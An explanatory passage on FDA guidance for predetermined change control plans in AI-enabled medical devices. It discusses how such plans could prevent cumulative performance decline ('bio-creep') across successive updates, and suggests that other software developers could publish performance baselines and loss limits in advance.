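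Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer that writes such a plan sets out its tests before it knows how a particular update will score. To prevent bio-creep, the plan would also need to name the versions that each update must match, the largest total loss of performance allowed and the number of mistaken approvals allowed. The 2019 FDA paper that prompted the work of Feng and colleagues contained no specific designs for such rules.

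The procedure covers medical devices, so developers of keyboards, code editors and general chatbots don't need such a plan. They could still adopt the practice and publish the baseline and loss limit in advance, which would let outsiders check whether a long series of individually acceptable updates had stayed within that limit.
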